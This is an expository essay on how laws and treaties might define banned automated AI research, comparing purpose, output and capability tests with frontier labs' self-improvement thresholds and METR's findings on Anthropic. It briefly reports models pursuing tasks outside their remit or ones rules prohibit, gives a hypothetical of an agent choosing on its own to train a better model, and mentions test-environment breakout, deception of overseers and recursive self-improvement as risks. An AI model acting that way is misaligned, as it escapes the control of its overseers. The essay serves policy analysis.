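# Defining prohibited automated AI research in treaties and statutes

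## What a ban on automated AI research would have to cover

Automated AI research is research or engineering that improves AI systems and is done entirely or mostly by AI systems. Computer scientists speculated about it for decades. It is now routine at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, and legislators, campaigners and some of the companies themselves want to forbid it or slow it down. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one.

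A ban on automated AI research must define the work it covers. This is difficult because a coding assistant that can repair a payroll program can also repair a program that trains AI models, and engineers build tests for dangerous behavior from much the same parts as training exercises.

### How a frontier model gets better

A large language model is a program with an enormous number of adjustable values, its parameters. Work on a new one starts with data. Engineers gather text and code, throw out duplicates and junk, and add synthetic data, which is text that an earlier model wrote. In pretraining, a training program runs this material past the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. That takes thousands of specialized chips and can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating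 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

A pretrained model has learned a great deal but doesn't reliably do what a user asks, so developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program or a second model gives each attempt a grade (the reward signal), and the training program strengthens whatever led to high grades. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, the model can learn from its own attempts without human examples.

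Alongside this work, researchers try new model designs and data mixes on small models and extrapolate from the results before committing months of chip time to them. Other engineers work on the code for the chips, including kernels, which are small programs that each run one mathematical operation on an AI chip. Training consists mostly of a few such operations repeated many times, so a faster kernel makes both training and use cheaper. Staff also test what the model can do, including things nobody wants it to do, and whether it behaves as they intended. Somebody then decides whether to release it or train it further.

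Much of this is capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Some of it isn't, and a drafter can't tell which is which from the name of the step. For example, engineers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write better code or to admit when it doesn't know something, and they do about the same work in both cases.

AI systems now do some of the work at each of these steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. AI agents, systems that run programs and take many actions in a row toward a goal, write most of the research code. They also generate and filter pretraining data, supply reward signals, build the data and environments for evaluations, summarize the results, and check one another's work. By Anthropic's own count, Claude writes more than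 90 percent of the code the company merges and "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development.

Humans have handed over more of the work of AI research than of the decisions about it. Pistillo and colleagues separate direction-setting, the choice of questions and experiments, from authorization, the approval of steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large pretraining run or a release. Both still rest mainly with humans, though their hold on direction-setting is less secure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

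In AI-assisted research, people choose the questions and judge the results while AI systems do part of the work. In autonomous research, AI systems choose, run and judge the steps without a person making decisions between steps. Anthropic's safety project has features of both, as a lot of real research probably does. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the gain came from human researchers who use AI as an assistant.

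### The loop, and why a cap on chips misses it

The worry behind the proposals is a feedback loop. An AI system that is good at research works like extra researchers, who help produce a better AI system, which then supplies more and faster researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, list four things that slow this loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

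Economists use one number, *r*, to compare the effect of a growing workforce with that of scarcer ideas. Roughly, *r* is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. If AI systems do all the research, progress fades over time when *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate when *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Those conditions may well not hold, since the data are limited, the uncertainty is large, and the calculation leaves out the other three obstacles.

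Lawmakers can already regulate hardware because chips are physical and countable, and several AI laws use the amount of computation in a training run as a threshold. But a treaty that caps every training run at *C* arithmetic operations does not limit the efficiency *e* of a developer's methods, and the strength of the model depends on *e* × *C*. If automated research doubles *e* three times, a run within the cap produces a model that would once have needed 8*C* operations.

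A cap on the number of chips leaves a similar gap, because better software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI researcher. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Improved systems can join the work almost at once, whereas adding hardware requires manufacturing and construction. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training, without another large pretraining run.

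Hardware limits might still slow automated AI research considerably, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that run on chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software gains alone couldn't cause runaway acceleration, and a chip cap would then slow the feedback loop directly. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but that finding concerns one company and doesn't show how much computing power its experiments needed. A drafter who doesn't want to depend on the answer has to regulate the research itself, and therefore define it.

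### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) sets out the usual requirements for a legal definition, and they apply to research with little adjustment.

People must be able to tell in advance whether the law covers what they are about to do. European lawyers call this legal certainty, and American courts apply a version of it when they strike down laws too vague for ordinary people to understand what is forbidden. A law that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would meet this requirement poorly, because the phrase is used in different ways. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) applies it to a system that can modify the mechanisms by which it improves itself, in ways that carry forward, and excludes an agent that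 only corrects its plan mid-task. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI, include a weaker form that occurs while people remain involved. An engineer who oversees agents while they retrain a model would not fall under Anthropic's definition but might fall under OpenAI's.

Inspectors must also be able to apply the definition without enormous effort. Anthropic points out that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that the inputs are general-purpose. Giving outsiders access only partly solves this problem. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. A government inspectorate could have stronger powers than METR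 had, but if a definition depends on facts of this kind, the public and rival states will still have to take the inspectors' word for the result.

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that the law should cover. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act is an example of over-inclusion. It defined an AI system as software that was built with any technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, for goals set by humans. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would classify almost all software as AI. Legislators narrowed the definition before adopting the Act in 2024. The other common fix for over-inclusion is a carve-out, an exception for a named kind of work, but a carve-out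 needs its own definition.

A ban on AI systems that build their successors with no human involvement would currently apply to nobody, since models can't yet do that, as Amodei acknowledges in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It would also leave out the AI-assisted work behind much of the speed-up that METR measured. Whether that is a defect depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to keep people in charge of AI development may not need to cover assisted research, but for a law meant to limit the pace of development, assisted research is most of what there is to regulate today. Drafters who haven't agreed on the purpose can disagree about whether a definition is too narrow even when they agree on every fact about a laboratory.

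The wording also has to remain effective as AI techniques change. A list of forbidden techniques from early 2024 could easily have missed the kind of reinforcement learning that drove later progress in mathematics and coding. The National Law Review argues that technical rules quickly become outdated when a technology improves itself. It proposes that regulators name the behavior they want to rule out, such as a system breaking out of its test environment or deceiving its overseers, and let each firm choose how to prevent it. Such a rule would probably stay relevant longer, but it governs how systems behave, so a company could comply fully while its AI systems carried out AI research without restriction.

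### Eight test activities

These demands conflict, and it is hard to see how badly without examples. All eight cases below could occur at a company that builds frontier models.

1. An engineer uses a coding assistant to fix a data loader, the program that feeds training data to the chips. She describes the bug, the assistant rewrites a few lines, and she reads the change before accepting it.
2. An agent rewrites a kernel, times it, and repeats until it runs much faster and still gives correct results. Nobody has changed the model, but every later training run that uses the kernel costs less.
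3. A conventional program with no AI in it tunes training settings, such as how far each training step moves the model's parameters. It tries hundreds of combinations on small models and keeps the one that works best.
4. A model writes training data for its successor, or grades the successor's answers during reinforcement learning. People designed the process, but they read only a sample of what the model produces.
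5. An agent builds a test for a dangerous capability, for instance whether a model can break into a computer network. It writes the tasks, the simulated network and the program that scores each attempt.
6. Several agents look for a way to make a model less deceptive. They propose methods, train versions of the model with each one, and compare how often the versions mislead a user.
7. Agents design and run pretraining experiments, looking for changes that would make the next model more capable. A person approves each experiment before it starts.
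8. Agents run the same pretraining experiments, and no person approves them. The agents read each result, choose the next experiment and start it themselves.

The two pretraining cases differ only in the approval, so it matters what counts as an approval. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, raises a similar problem because it restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around this restriction, and the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. For AI development, The National Law Review suggests that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. An inspector can audit these documents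 more easily than the reviewer's understanding. If a log shows that somebody approved four hundred experiments in an afternoon, the inspector still has to work out whether that person had any real chance of refusing one. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of agents' output already force reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping the work and handing the review to more agents.

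## Defining the ban by purpose or by output

A drafter can define forbidden research by its purpose, meaning what people want the work to achieve, or by its output, such as a more capable or cheaper model. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for legislators and regulators, assumes that no single legal definition of AI is correct and that each suits some contexts better than others. The choice between purpose and output affects what evidence an inspector needs and at what point someone breaks the law.

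The two clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any bill or treaty. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score a model.

> *Purpose clause (illustration).* No person may use AI systems to carry out, wholly or mainly, research or engineering whose primary purpose is to make AI systems more capable, or to make equally capable ones cheaper to train or run.

> *Output clause (illustration).* No person may use AI systems to do all or most of any research or engineering that results in (a) an AI system that scores at least 5 points higher than its predecessor on the regulator's benchmarks, or (b) an efficiency gain of at least 5 percent, measured as training or use per hour of chip time at equal performance.

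The table shows how both clauses apply to the eight test activities. For this comparison, an AI system counts as "mainly" carrying out the work whenever it does the hands-on part, so any difference between the columns comes only from purpose and output.

| Test activity | Purpose clause | Output clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data loader repair | Outside if the purpose is a working program; covered if the purpose is the better model that the program helps to train | Covered if the bug kept chips idle and the repair raises efficiency by 5 percent |
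| 2. Faster kernel | Covered, since lower cost is the point | Covered at 5 percent or more |
| 3. Conventional tuning program | Outside, because no AI system does the work | Outside, for the same reason |
| 4. Model-written training data or grades | Covered if the aim is ability, outside if the aim is, say, honesty | Unknown until the successor exists, and then hard to credit to the data |
| 5. Test for a dangerous capability | Outside | Outside, unless somebody later trains a model on the tasks |
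| 6. Search for a less deceptive model | Outside | Covered if the method happens to raise scores by 5 points |
| 7. Pretraining experiments with approval | Covered | Covered only if an experiment succeeds |
| 8. Pretraining experiments without approval | Covered | Covered only if an experiment succeeds |

Neither clause separates the last two rows. Human approval matters only to the words "wholly or mainly", and both clauses share those.

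Covering the data loader repair looks like a mistake. A drafter might exclude it by measuring efficiency in arithmetic operations instead of chip time, since the repair saves no arithmetic. Unfortunately, that would mostly exclude the kernel too, because a faster kernel usually does much the same arithmetic in less time.

### Proving what the work was for

Criminal law has several tests for state of mind, and they can give different results for the same project. Suppose a manager has agents look for a way to make a model less deceptive. Their best method trains the model to check its claims before it answers, which also raises its coding scores. Under an intent test, the manager breaks the rule only if she ran the project in order to get the coding gain. Under a knowledge test, she breaks it if she knew the gain would follow, whether or not she wanted it. Under a primary-purpose test, she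 can have several aims, and the result depends on which mattered most.

To establish intent, an investigator would look at research plans, staff messages and the instructions people gave the agents. The instructions may be better evidence than courts usually get, since someone has to write down what she wants before an agent can start. Proving knowledge depends largely on dates. If the logs show that the manager opened a report of the coding gain in March and kept the project running in April, she knew about the gain when she continued. To determine primary purpose, the investigator would check budgets and usage logs to see which team paid, how much chip time went into measuring deception and how much into measuring coding, and whether the method was used in the next frontier model.

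*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at mental work. It would restrict research and look for violations through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough to make such enforcement conceivable. This small number is less reassuring once AI agents do the research, because a handful of people can then direct a great deal of it. The proposed inspections of permitted training runs may remain more effective. Inspectors would verify that the runs use only approved methods and would treat a novel method as evidence of restricted research, whatever the researcher's stated aims.

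Courts regularly decide questions of purpose, such as whether a killer meant to kill. A purpose test can also have some effect even where nobody could win a prosecution. A company that can't admit to automating AI research can't easily advertise the jobs, pitch the plan to investors or publish the results. Many researchers would also rather do work that their society approves of.

Most work at a frontier company has more than one motive. Making a model less deceptive, for example, also makes it a better product. The staff may never have ranked their aims, which leaves the company's lawyers free to argue afterwards for whichever "primary" purpose suits the company. A knowledge test avoids the ranking but covers too much, since almost any engineer at such a company knows that her work contributes to the next model.

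Once a ban is in force, companies can also relabel their research, presenting a plan for a more capable model as a plan for a more reliable one without changing the experiments. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a lawyer who has worked at multinational technology companies, compares this to tax avoidance. Multinationals go right up to the legal line, prove with audited books that they haven't crossed it, and still do "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent.

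One answer is to presume the purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's example text for governments that want to prevent superintelligence, assumes that AI development aims to create superintelligence if it lacks authorization from the treaty's agency and exceeds the treaty's limits on training runs. Developers can't avoid this rule by relabeling their work, but purpose matters little because the limit on training runs decides the case. Research that makes each permitted run more productive stays within that limit.

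Agents also make it unclear whose purpose counts. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut the cost of its customer-service line, and the agent decides on its own to train a better model. No person had the forbidden aim, and although the agent arguably did, it isn't a legal person. Broadly similar behavior does occur. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has published findings on models that pursue tasks outside the original one, or tasks that the rules explicitly prohibit.

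If only people's instructions count, a company can keep its instructions vague and leave the forbidden part to the agent. But counting every sub-goal as the company's own would let it commit an offense through a detour that nobody could have predicted. A sensible rule would probably hold the company responsible for sub-goals that its staff knew about or would have found with reasonable checks of the logs. *How to Count AIs* proposes a more ambitious approach, an "Algorithmic Corporation" that humans own and AIs run, which would tie an agent's actions to a human owner. This would give a court a defendant, but the court would still have to decide which of the agents' recorded plans amounted to the corporation's purpose.

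### Measuring what comes out

An output test doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The loosest version forbids AI systems from producing a more capable model, but "more capable" is hard to judge because a new version may write better code and worse French. Benchmarks make the comparison definite, but somebody has to choose them, and a model can improve a good deal at things that none of them measures. In a third kind of test, engineers train one model with the old method and one with the new method until both reach the same score, then compare the computing power each one took.

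Some long-run figures exist for the cost test. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Some advances are far bigger than this average. The proposal also cites Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the transformer, the design behind most large language models, gave a 7.2-fold reduction by itself, or about two years of progress.

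A threshold of 5 percent would easily cover a leap like the transformer. It does badly against small steps. Under the specimen clause an efficiency gain of 4 percent is legal. If an agent finds four such gains in a row, and they don't overlap, efficiency rises by a factor of

1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 ≈ 1.17,

which is a gain of about 17 percent with no violation at any step. Twenty-eight steps of 4 percent multiply to about 3. A laboratory whose agents found one every thirteen days could therefore match the historical rate of improvement and never break the rule.

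The obvious fix is a cumulative threshold, which measures the total gain since a fixed date or against a fixed reference model. Two steps of 4 percent make 8.2 percent, so the second step crosses the line. But the engineer who makes it breaks the law with a change no bigger than the legal first one, which she may not have known about. The legislator must also decide what to do when people made the first improvement and agents made the second, or when the first came from a published paper. An anti-splitting clause, which adds up the parts of one project, raises similar questions. Lowering the threshold instead helps little, because scores vary between training runs of the same model, and below some level nobody can tell a gain from chance.

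Timing is a worse problem, since nobody knows what research will produce until it is done. Agents might run a hundred pretraining experiments, of which only one succeeds. Under the output clause, only the successful experiment was illegal, but all of them looked the same when they started, so the rule gives no legal certainty. By the time the regulator knows the result, the agents have already found the method. A court can order a company to delete a model, but it can't make the staff forget a method they have read, which may be short enough to fit on a page.

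Output rules also give developers a reason not to measure improvements. If a company never compares old and new methods, it has no record of a 5 percent gain. A regulator could require the comparison after every change, but this would use considerable chip time. The regulator could also run the comparison itself, but it would need the company's code.

The size of a gain is also weak evidence of whether a feedback loop exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change to one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability. In its account, improvement is recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. The specimen clause prohibits a 6 percent gain in a kernel's efficiency even though no AI system has become a better researcher. But it covers an agent that becomes much better at designing experiments only if one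 of the regulator's benchmarks tests for that skill.

A law could try to forbid the feedback loop itself. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, another forum post, suggests restricting AI that can modify its behavior without a training process that includes a human. The post lists difficulties with this proposal, including that someone could combine two systems that have no feedback loop into one that does. A commenter adds that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and an unqualified ban would cover those.

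Human involvement may also be the wrong thing to check. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), how closed the self-improvement loop is depends on the whole development process, so the loop can be highly closed even when many people take part, provided the process evaluates and absorbs the AI's contributions efficiently. To establish that a loop existed, an inspector would have to trace how one model's results were used to make the next.

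### Bans defined by catastrophe

Some campaigners define what they want to ban by the disaster it could lead to, for instance as any AI that might cause human extinction. In the LessWrong post, the lawyer objects that a rule that depends on the final outcome can't apply until the outcome has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. Lawmakers in other fields intervene earlier. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security measures even if no deliberate breach has occurred, and American export law penalizes the unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of the supplier's intent. The lawyer wants AI law to forbid precursors in the same way, with thresholds as definite as those for nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The post's examples of precursors are capabilities, such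 as autonomous replication and systematic deception.

The claim is logically right about any definition that requires the catastrophe to occur, but serious drafts don't use such a definition. A commenter objected that most proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, use limits on computation or chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and applied it to the language of advocacy.

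Recent bills define the systems they cover by what those systems could do. According to Mondaq, the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill covers a system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to neutralize or circumvent the authorities. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as including AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. Regulators could apply either definition before any harm occurred, if they could measure the capability.

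A definition based on outcomes can also apply before any harm occurs if it covers foreseeable risks. California's law on frontier developers, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

So the timing argument fails against most of the important texts, but guidance is still a problem. An engineer can't tell from the British definition whether tomorrow's experiment is a step toward the kind of system it defines. The British bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build such a system, which suggests that its drafters recognized the problem.

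Some replies to the lawyer's post discuss what a precise list would miss. One commenter cites the American assault-weapons ban, which named models, listed features and limited magazine capacity. The commenter argues that much of the ban concerned how a gun looked, that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and that the law largely failed to reduce gun violence because the listed features had little to do with the danger. The same commenter says that after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, university researchers took about four months to add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. No list of large training runs would have included that work. *An International Agreement* raises the same worry about approaches other than deep learning, because they might need far less computing power.

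The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. As another commenter observes, nobody knows the critical mass for AGI. And international inspectors use the figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium to decide how much missing material should worry them, but staying below it doesn't make a bomb program legal.

One reply reverses the definition, counting every AI system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable. Someone answered that a nuclear treaty written this way would cover a glass of tap water. The commenter with the assault-weapons example prefers a long list plus a catch-all forbidding any way to build a superintelligence that the list missed. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lends this some support, though it is about the conduct of government AI systems. It argues that nobody can agree in advance on rules for every imaginable scenario, and that clever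 AIs will be good at finding the gaps. The lawyer answers that companies will instruct their in-house counsel to find a way around whatever governments sign, and that a catch-all would give them plenty to argue about.

A commenter who works in Tokyo thinks vagueness can be an advantage. The commenter says Japan's tax authority keeps the limits ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but can still act against a company that exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer doubted that this would work in Europe and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

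Experience with the EU AI Act gives some reason for that doubt. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. One unreported incident and one person's account of the Japanese tax authority are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that vague wording restrains companies when they expect the agency to interpret it against them, and otherwise lets them interpret it for themselves.

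A treaty can also keep its list precise and allow quick changes. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the head of the agency can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the agency's council approves it. This helps with methods the agency knows about, but the list would still omit a method that a company's AI agents found last week and that the company is keeping secret.

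### Purpose plus foreseeable effect

Drafters can combine the two tests, as the same draft treaty does. Its parties may not "seek to develop" superintelligence, which is a purpose test, and may not permit activities that "materially advance" toward it, which is an effect test. The stated reason for the effect test is that nobody is certain when further progress would produce superintelligence.

Each test covers cases that the other misses. The purpose test applies from the first day of a project, whether or not the project succeeds, so it covers the ninety-nine unsuccessful pretraining experiments that the effect test would allow. The effect test covers developers who deny the purpose or never had it, including the company whose customer-service agent trained a model without being told to.

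An effect test based on results would bring back the timing problem. A foreseeable-effect test avoids it because the standard is what a competent developer would have expected when the work began. The relevant evidence, such as small-scale results, internal forecasts and earlier projects of the same kind, exists by then, so an investigator can look for it without waiting to see how the research turns out. A company also gains little by relabelling its work, because the test doesn't depend on what the company wrote down. Legislators have used similar language before. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and rules on dangerous biology refer to results that scientists can reasonably anticipate.

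A foreseeable-effect test has to apply to the program of research as a whole. Most pretraining experiments fail, so a developer can truthfully claim that no particular experiment was likely to improve the model, even though a program of several hundred experiments is very likely to improve it. Similarly, the series of 4 percent gains foreseeably reaches the threshold, although each gain is below it.

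The ban's scope also depends on whether research must meet both tests or only one. If a violation requires both a forbidden purpose and a foreseeable effect, the search for a less deceptive model is legal even when everyone expects it to improve coding scores. A company can then protect almost any project by calling it safety research. If either test is enough, that label no longer protects the project, but the genuine safety project is also illegal unless the law makes an exception for it. The draft treaty prohibits research that meets either test and lets its agency authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, among other things.

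Drafters also have to decide which effect people must foresee. The treaty's test concerns progress toward superintelligence, which specialists don't know how to judge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the dynamics of self-improvement as poorly understood. Improvement might fizzle out because developers can't scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the quality they need, or the resources needed to sustain it might grow explosively. A defendant could call a respectable expert witness for either view. It is much easier to predict whether a program of kernel work will cut the cost of training by a tenth, and engineers make forecasts like that whenever they decide what to work on next. A test based on the near effect would be easier to prove, but it would also cover a good deal of ordinary engineering that leads to nothing close to superintelligence.

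## Defining the ban by what an AI system can do

A capability-based definition covers AI systems that can do certain things, whether or not anyone uses them to do those things. Such a clause might forbid building or running a system that can do an experienced AI researcher's work at a similar cost. An inspector would examine the system itself, so the developer's motives wouldn't matter, and the rule could apply before the system had improved anything.

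The most developed examples come from AI companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. All three frameworks include thresholds for AI research abilities.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still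 the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI does not specify what more a superhuman research scientist would have to do.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The framework gives no figure for "substantially" and no dates for "historical", and it reports no findings about particular models.

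Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations as evidence, with alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches the capability level. It may also use its own record of how much AI has sped up its research. It reasons that a terrorist might work harder than the company's testers to get a model to help with dangerous biology, but nobody is likely to put much more effort into machine-learning research than Google does.

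Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect a sustained acceleration to "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

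To meet the twofold test, progress must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic saw without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which multiply to a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). At one and a half times the rate, it would bring a 27-fold gain (9^1.5). Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other inputs.

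One of these thresholds, "can replace our researchers", describes an AI system, while another, "progress has doubled", describes a company, including its staff, chips and working habits. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from a model alone. An inspector who tested the model in isolation could therefore miss the acceleration.

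### Testing for research ability

Testers can start with a suite of research-engineering tasks. In each task, an agent gets a computer, a working program and a score to improve, for instance by making a kernel faster or training a small model to make fewer errors within a time limit. Human experts then attempt the same tasks to provide a baseline, because the agent's score is hard to interpret on its own.

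How an AI system compares with human experts depends on how much time both get. METR's RE-Bench, a suite of seven AI research engineering tasks, came out in 2024 with results from 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts narrowly led, and with thirty-two hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but a law that forbids systems "at expert level" still has to specify the number of hours.

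Task suites also saturate, which means that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic's research tests were near that point when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In February 2026 it decided that the next model, Opus 4.6, did not cross the research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

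A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model can't do something harder, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore suggests designing "limit evals" that are about as hard as the dangerous task itself. For biological weapons, a tester could have the model guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. A safe equivalent for AI research is hard to find. The most faithful test would give agents many chips and several months to build a better model, which is what the law is supposed to prevent.

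Companies can also ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. METR collected informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, and The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The average had doubled within a few months. Such estimates are hard to interpret. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging their effect.

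Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Even an accurate answer about productivity wouldn't show how much faster research gets done. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and an agent does it eight times as fast. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding could only double the project's speed. People also change what they code when coding takes less effort. In the discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's code output, one participant describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

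The most direct method is to measure progress itself. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into one index, which METR plotted against time. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then had to find a cause other than training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they couldn't explain why it had lasted. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and that its range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3.

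That estimate depends on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain. A regulator using this measure would therefore need the scores of internal models and the right to demand them. The index also covers only what benchmarks can measure, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes as "well specified tasks".

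### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

A rule of this kind would be hard to enforce, as Anthropic's 2026 findings show. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not meet the acceleration test. Its August risk report again put its models below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to a lack of access.

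According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated in September that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, which allows for a doubling but doesn't establish one. When METR published its estimate on November 5, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

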